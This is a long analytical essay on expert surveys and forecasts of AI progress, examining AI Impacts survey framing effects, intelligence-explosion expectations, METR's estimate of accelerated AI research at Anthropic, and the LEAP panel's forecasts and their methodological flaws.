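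Response rates have fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. A low rate is normal for such a long mailing list and doesn't by itself bias the result, but it leaves more room for bias. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, in particular, are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which the team draws names. A related problem had already appeared in the 2023 survey, where people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between working in industry and the dates people gave. That is reassuring about industry as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the few laboratories whose staff see new systems months before anyone else.

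### Two dates for nearly the same event

The last column of the table shows an inconsistency in the forecasts. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, but in every survey its forecast date is at least 56 years later.

This can happen even if every respondent is consistent. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the results posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that the team asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation. The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views about AI, and the difference in their answers must come mostly from the questions.

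Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and mention several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse, which would push their dates later. This may explain some of the gap, but the questions about truck drivers and shop workers also lacked the assumption, and people still expected those jobs to become automatable fairly soon. For the explanation to work, the possibility of disruption would have to affect distant dates much more than near ones.

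The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents estimated when full automation would arrive only after naming an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In 2023, 91 of the suggestions fell under computing and mathematics, 77 under the sciences and 56 under healthcare. Respondents therefore reached the final question with a hard-to-automate job in mind, often one close to their own work, and had just estimated how long it would take to automate. To be consistent, they could not then give an earlier date for all occupations. People asked about HLMI had not just named such a job, and may have pictured a general level of ability instead of the job hardest to automate. A survey could test this by asking a random half of the participants about full automation without the preceding questions.

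Respondents may also not think of a job as a bundle of tasks. Someone might believe that a machine could do everything a surgeon does and still doubt that it could be a surgeon, even though respondents were told to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage. Sarma and colleagues treat the gap between the two forecasts as a framing effect, in which people give different answers about the same event because the wording differs. Grace and colleagues leave open whether respondents saw it as the same event.

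The 2023 survey contains a third estimate, based on respondents' experience of progress in their own areas of AI. The team asked people how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take twenty years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. The formula seems to count from when a person entered the area. If so, the remaining time would be shorter still. But Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. A few slow areas could delay automation of the last jobs for decades, so the calculation can't rule out the later date.

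The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk in years since 2022 but not in proportion. In 2016, researchers expected full automation to take 2.7 times as long as HLMI. By December 2024, both dates had moved earlier, but the ratio had risen to 4.1, with full automation 74 years away and HLMI 18. Researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at everything by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, so the first date should be quoted with the second.

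### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The form of the question also makes a large difference. In 2023, the 875 people who received the fixed-probabilities form produced a forecast for HLMI of 17 years, or 2040, while the 837 who received the fixed-years form produced one of 34 years, or 2057. The survey assigned the forms at random, so there is no reason to think that the two groups held different beliefs about AI. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two.

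The effect was smaller in earlier surveys. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities form brought dates about 29% closer. Zhang and colleagues give 57% for 2019, but their coefficient of −0.570 converts to a reduction of about 43%. In 2023 the reduction was 50%. These figures show that the effect has persisted, but they are weak evidence that it is growing, because the first two come from regressions and the third from pooled forecasts.

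Nobody has established why the two forms of the question produce different forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. One possibility is that one form makes it easier to express doubt. Someone asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely has to assume that there is such a year or write "never", while someone asked for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years can write 2%, 5% and 15% without committing to anything beyond that. The curve fitted to those low numbers then gives a very distant date.

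Question form does not explain the drop from 2022 to 2023, since even the form that produces longer forecasts gave 34 years, below the 37 years that both forms together gave in 2022. But it could easily create a false regional gap between separate surveys. If one team asked researchers in China for a number of years and another asked researchers in the United States for probabilities, the Chinese forecast might be half as long as the American one even if the two groups agreed. That gap would be larger than the rough estimate of the regional gap in 2023.

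### The age of the answers

AI Impacts published the most recent survey in the series 21 months after conducting it, and respondents answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. That is a long delay for a series whose main forecast once moved by 13 years in 14 months. Other forecasts have moved since 2023. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. However, Metaculus forecasters are not mainly AI researchers, and the site defines the event differently from the survey.

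Newer polls of researchers can't extend the series. In an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% of 103 researchers said artificial general intelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined it as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

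## Whether experts expect a sudden acceleration

A forecast of when HLMI will arrive doesn't settle whether progress would then continue at its usual pace or suddenly speed up in an intelligence explosion. Survey teams have asked about this since at least 2012.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups and received 170 responses to 549 invitations. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

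Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence. A separate question asked how good or bad human-level machines would be for humanity in the long run. The table gives medians for superintelligence and the average probability of an existential catastrophe:

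| Group | Responses | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The Greek researchers answered almost exactly as the most cited authors did, although many of the most cited authors were American. The two groups also gave the same median year, 2050, for a 50% chance of human-level machines. The people who had come to Oxford to discuss building general intelligence were the outliers. In this survey, professional circle seems to have mattered more than country to how people answered.

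The evidence for that is weak, because only about 10% of the Greek association's members replied. The two groups had 26 and 29 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the countries.

The overall median probability of superintelligence within 30 years was 75%, and Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect it in less than 30 years. But 42% of the responses came from the general intelligence conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Among the most cited authors, the median was 50%. No group's median for superintelligence within two years was above 15%.

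Sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. They found no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to show a difference.

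### Even odds on the argument, longer odds on the event

The AI Impacts surveys approached the subject with three questions. One asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Another asked how likely it was that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster within 2 and 30 years of HLMI. The last asked, for the same two periods, about AI vastly better than humans in all professions. The medians Grace and colleagues report hardly changed in seven years:

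| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | even chance | even chance | even chance |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence, so "even chance", which covered 41% to 60%, does not mean a 50% chance of one.

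The wording supports their reading, because respondents judged only whether the feedback loop from automated research *could* bring the tenfold speed-up. Someone may find the argument broadly correct and still doubt that the loop will run at full strength, perhaps because experiments take time or governments intervene. For example, a respondent might give the argument a 50% chance of being right and, if it is right, a 60% chance that an explosion follows. She would then put the chance of an explosion by this route at 30%.

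The answers about faster progress are similar. The median probability rises from 20% two years after HLMI to 80% after thirty years. If it rises evenly, it reaches 26% after five years and 50% after sixteen. If most of the rise comes early, with each doubling of the time adding the same amount, it reaches 40% after five years and 50% after about eight. On either assumption, a dramatic speed-up within five years of HLMI is less likely than not. The probability of vastly superhuman AI reaches 50% later, some 17 to 24 years after HLMI.

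These calculations are rough, because the person with the median answer for 2 years may not be the person with the median answer for 30. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that each participant saw only one of the three questions, so we cannot use the answers to see how one person's views fit together. A median of "even chance" could also occur either because nearly everyone is unsure or because there are as many believers as disbelievers.

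Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers about what would follow it did not change. Researchers seem to have decided that human-level machines were closer without expecting a more abrupt transition. Their median probabilities for vastly superhuman AI, 10% and 60%, are also close to what the Greek researchers and the most cited authors had told Müller and Bostrom a decade earlier, although the older survey used a weaker definition of human-level machines.

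The comparison stops at 2023 and leaves out the December 2024 answers, so it can't show whether the medians stayed steady when the HLMI forecast moved forward again.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers for their reasons. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The team found ten participants through personal connections and recommendations, and the rest through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI. Most had therefore probably thought about the question more than a typical researcher.

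Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole cycles of research without people. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves.

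Many of the same people still doubted that growth would be explosive. In sixteen interviews, participants gave technical reasons for doubt. Limits on computing power came up in eleven interviews, and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good research ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few very valuable ones. The student added that a model trained on existing work tends to learn what is typical.

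The main division was between company and university researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Participants offered several explanations for the difference. People at the companies had seen earlier objections fail one after another, while academics said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks. Researchers who believe in the clear path tend to leave universities for companies, and companies need to impress investors. These explanations could all be true, and 25 interviews can't determine how much each contributes.

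The counts are approximate. The first author alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for some of the results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep advanced research systems increasingly to themselves. In the results, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release these systems expected this.

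### Reports of scepticism in China, Germany and the United Kingdom

A few interviewees also remarked on national differences. A professor at a Chinese university said that people discussing the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies wanted to build applications and make money. Participants with European perspectives, particularly on Germany and the United Kingdom, reported similar scepticism, which one doctoral student contrasted with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset." Field and colleagues call the international evidence speculative because they have so little of it.

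Such reports are evidence that the sceptical view exists and that a well-placed observer found it common, but they don't establish how many researchers in any of these countries hold it. People who reply to a professor on Weibo are not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers, and a company may concentrate on products even while its staff expect an explosion. The professor's account also groups people who say an explosion is impossible with people who say it is years away, though the two groups disagree.

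Both people quoted are academics, and the comparison is between Europe and Silicon Valley. Academics were more sceptical across the whole study, so the apparent difference between countries may be a difference between universities and companies. The study could not separate the two, because its definition of a leading AI company covered only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A better test would compare academics across countries and, separately, company staff across countries.

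The professor's remarks are compatible with the finding that people who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner, because a researcher can expect human-level machines by 2040 and still think that progress afterwards will be gradual.

### Measured acceleration in 2026

About a month after the last interviews, progress at one of the companies seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Human researchers remain in control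 and mostly use the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

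The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative analyses of benchmark scores, and 1.4 times when the data include models from all developers. Faster progress also doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

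Even a doubling is far less than the explosion described in the AI Impacts questionnaire, which defined it as overall technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast. METR measured how quickly one company's models improve on well-specified tasks. Its report is better evidence that a feedback loop has started than that the loop will lead to such an explosion.

The companies' own figures also changed quickly. Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), who collect these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, complain that each company reports voluntarily and uses its own measures. They also note that people still set the overall direction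 of research and make the most important decisions.

One experiment from the summer of 2026 suggests why. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could answer open research questions, and twelve of its co-authors gave their expectations beforehand. Only one was confident that the agents would write a paper good enough for the original researchers to accept. When asked what would cause a failure, seven chose creativity and judgement, and one chose execution. The agents completed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. Two papers are a small test, but the result fits the distinction that many of Field and colleagues' participants had drawn.

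### Forecasts that moved within months

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it pushed its dates back, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

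The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter.

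In November the change was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

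METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its former rate. One simple way to get that number is to start with METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 and attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

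The same calculation with the estimate of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models, gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. The November forecast therefore relies heavily on one contested number, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. The forecast is better evidence that some close observers have changed their minds than that the explosion will begin in 2027.

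Others also revised their views or wrote with new urgency. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its report, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company said it "may imminently meet". METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two months before the METR report, academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic in co-writing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their co-authorship suggests that the subject has become more respectable than some of the academics interviewed in 2025 had found it, though it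 does not show that they expect an explosion.

The AI Impacts answers from 2023, and even the interviews from 2025, may therefore no longer describe what experts think. But the people who publicly changed their minds in 2026 follow AI progress professionally, and several already expected rapid change. Their views are weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers who answered in 2023 think now, and even weaker evidence of what researchers in Greece or China think. The wider field's median answers on this subject did not change when ChatGPT appeared, so it would be rash to assume that they have changed now.

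Repeating the old questions would only partly settle the matter. Two of the three ask about the period after HLMI, but the acceleration that METR describes began while people were still running the research. A respondent who expects an explosion to start before HLMI could not easily say so in answering those two questions.

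## The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI's effect on society

Most of the forecasts so far are about what machines will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts how much AI will change society. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. This makes it easier to see whether individual experts change their minds than in the AI Impacts surveys, which mostly question different people each time.

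### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the results of the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A total of 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. To recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, the team invited the most cited authors in AI, lead authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, contributors to leading language models and researchers at think tanks. Invitees could also recommend others, and the team asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

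Of the 4,013 people on the team's invitation lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. The response rate was below the 10% who answered AI Impacts in December 2024, but LEAP takes much more time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about twelve minutes for the whole 2016 questionnaire. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute offers prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

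Some 28% of the people who joined the panel had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of invitees. The team counted anyone working on AI safety as having such ties. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones, which hardly changed the results. This is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the laboratory staff who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer surveys, the results will still miss their views, even with more weight given to their colleagues.

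The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. But individual answers overlapped a lot, and a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. In 69% of the forecasts, superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts. Where they did, they usually expected less progress.

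Forecasts differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel provides only weak evidence about whether people inside those companies think differently.

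Experts still disagreed widely. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 10% or less of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 50% or more. To measure such disagreement, the team fitted a distribution to each person's answers and split the total variation into two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

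The first part measures how unsure each expert is, and the second measures how much the experts disagree. Across all questions that allowed this calculation, each part accounted for about half of the total.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The statistician Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger effect than the last. The institute used six of its levels:

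| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A commercially successful invention, important in its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video cassette recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | The printing press, agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
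| 10 | An epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Panelists divided 100% among these levels according to how much "net impact on human society" they expected AI to have by the end of 2040. The word "net" is ambiguous. Someone who expects equally enormous benefits and harms could reasonably choose a high level because society would change so much, or a low one because the benefits and harms would cancel out.

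In the summer of 2025, experts gave an average probability of 63% that AI would be at least a technology of the century, while the public gave 43%. Experts gave a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, and the public gave 22%. Experts also gave a 16% chance that AI would rank no higher than a technology of the year.

A panelist could expect AI to be a technology of the century without expecting a societal discontinuity, because electricity, one of the examples for level 8, spread too slowly to count as one. The scale doesn't measure speed, but the 2040 deadline partly makes up for this. For AI to have had as large an effect as electricity by then, most of the change would have to come within about 18 years of ChatGPT's release. If the panelists took the deadline literally, the 63% is a forecast of change that is both fast and large. But some may have thought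 only that historians will one day rank AI beside electricity.

Some experts explained in writing why they expected less. One thought the highest levels would require sustained exponential growth, and pointed out that natural growth, such as that of bacteria, eventually levels off. Another argued that AI companies' predictions were too aggressive because bottlenecks matter more as everything around them speeds up. If world shipping grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now. Similarly, AI could make many kinds of work much faster, and the few kinds it can't do could then hold back the economy. Optimists replied that AI will improve itself, or that it differs from earlier inventions because it could surpass human intelligence as well as assist it.

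This disagreement about the economic effects of capable AI may matter more than disagreement about when it will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a related survey by several of the same researchers, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. If the same is true of society as a whole, agreement on a date for human-level AI would still leave much disagreement about whether AI will transform society.

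### A small move upward

The institute repeated the Richter question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the new averages: experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Adding these up gives the following comparison with 2025:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
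|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 or above | 63% | 70% | 65.5% |
| Level 9 or above | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

Some panelists had left in the meantime, so it is more reliable to compare the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a fifth of a step on the scale. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving their gap with the experts. The public's average barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25.

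The panel as a whole became slightly more inclined to expect a large impact, but individual answers changed much more than these averages. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

The change looks bigger when measured by the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the single most likely outcome, which grew from 38% to 53%. But a small shift in an expert's probabilities can change which level they consider most likely. An expert who moves from 31% on level 7 and 30% on level 8 to the reverse has hardly changed their mind, but is counted as having switched levels.

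### Eighty per cent, and then 2050

In the same survey, the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked in what year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

The definition is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes the standard as "top human performance", which would be stricter still.)

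The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance in that case that it arrives by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the overall probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, since the medians of the two answers may come from different people.

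Splitting the question in two also lets panelists express doubt about whether AGI will arrive separately from doubt about when. The curves fitted to the AI Impacts answers combine the two kinds of doubt.

We can't tell from these dates whether LEAP's experts are more sceptical than the conference authors who in December 2024 put high-level machine intelligence at 2042. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, but harder because the machine has to beat very good professionals. The LEAP date is also the year in which a majority of the panel agrees that the technology exists, which could be some time after it is first built.

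### A share of votes is not a probability

The most disputed LEAP result comes from the first survey in 2025. In it, the institute described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that supports human workers without replacing them. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. It writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures on its own.

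Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert gave 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These figures are forecasts of a vote, not probabilities that each scenario will happen. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. After readers objected online, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

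The difference is easy to see with some simple algebra. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, she expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, some people will choose "rapid" anyway, and she expects their share to be *b*. On average, the share she should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Here are three imaginary experts with very different beliefs:

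| | Probability of rapid progress (*p*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (*b*) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| Second expert | 22% | 70% | 10% | 23% |
| Third expert | 38% | 60% | 0% | 23% |

All three would answer 23%, although the third thinks rapid progress is more than nine times as likely as the first does. An expert's answer is guaranteed to equal their probability of rapid progress only if they are sure that every panelist will judge correctly whether it has happened.

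Panelists also may not have done this calculation. The institute scores estimates of this kind by their squared error, and under that rule the best answer is the average share, as in the table. A panelist who instead gave the most likely result of the vote would give a different number. The second expert, who thinks progress probably won't be rapid, would answer 10%. Others may have read the question as asking for a probability. One superforecaster later said he had done so, and he probably wasn't the only one, since the paper initially presented the answers as probabilities. We can't recover the experts' probabilities from the published figures, even roughly.

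Members of the team defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute would have no agreed result to score a direct forecast against. It can, however, count votes and reward people who predict the count well. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for the probability of each scenario and left that answer unscored.

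Critics also objected that the scenarios included no option for less progress than the slow one. That scenario already has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. The team replied that panelists only had to predict which scenario would be the *best* match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The 28% therefore combines people who will choose the slow scenario because it describes 2030 well with people who will choose it because there is no slower option.

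The later AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but for this one the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree. The answers therefore estimate the chance of agreement, not of AGI itself.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reused the scenarios, asking panelists to estimate the risk of a catastrophe if AI progress by 2030 had been slow or rapid. It defined a catastrophe as an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of one by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The 28% and 23% from the earlier survey can't be used as weights to combine these estimates into one overall risk, because they are expected shares of a vote.

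### Checking the panel against events

Most LEAP questions have rules for deciding the right answer, so we can already compare a few forecasts with what happened. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

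The forecast was too low, but GPT-5.2's score is weak evidence of how far the experts underestimated the models' general ability at programming. GPT-5.2 was tested on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and a reader who commented on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. A model whose true success rate was 14% would still solve five or more about 5% of the time. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower. The institute says this can't make the forecast correct, because under its rules the answer will be at least 33%.

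Two other checks also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. Earlier research by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Since the record can only rise, the 3.4-hour forecast will probably prove too low.

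The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon quadrupled each year from its level in May 2026, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. Murphy and colleagues considered fourfold to tenfold annual growth likely, with considerable uncertainty, but growth could slow.

None of these checks involves AI's effect on society. A panel that underestimates coding scores may also underestimate social change, but it could overestimate it if institutions are slow to use what the models can do. The Richter forecasts for 2040 can't be settled for many years, and even then people will have to judge whether AI is comparable to electricity or the printing press.

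### A largely American panel

LEAP provides little evidence about regional differences. Its public sample is entirely American, and 67% of the experts in its first survey lived in North America. Murphy and colleagues weight the experts so that about 60% live in North America, 23% in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% elsewhere, in line with the people they first set out to invite. The team recruited from a list of AI laboratories that includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, but some of its other sources were American by design, such as a standing panel of US economists and conferences held in the United States or online.

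LEAP's published results compare forecasts across professions and among experts, superforecasters and the public. None of the results described here is split by country or continent, though the panel is probably large enough for a rough regional comparison. If 14% of the 339 experts live in Asia, that is about 47 people, compared with 68 in the Asian group of the 2016 survey. If the experts' AGI dates varied as much as those in 2016, a gap as large as the one found then would be clear. But LEAP records where people live, while the AI Impacts surveys group them by where they took their first degree, so the regional groups would not match.

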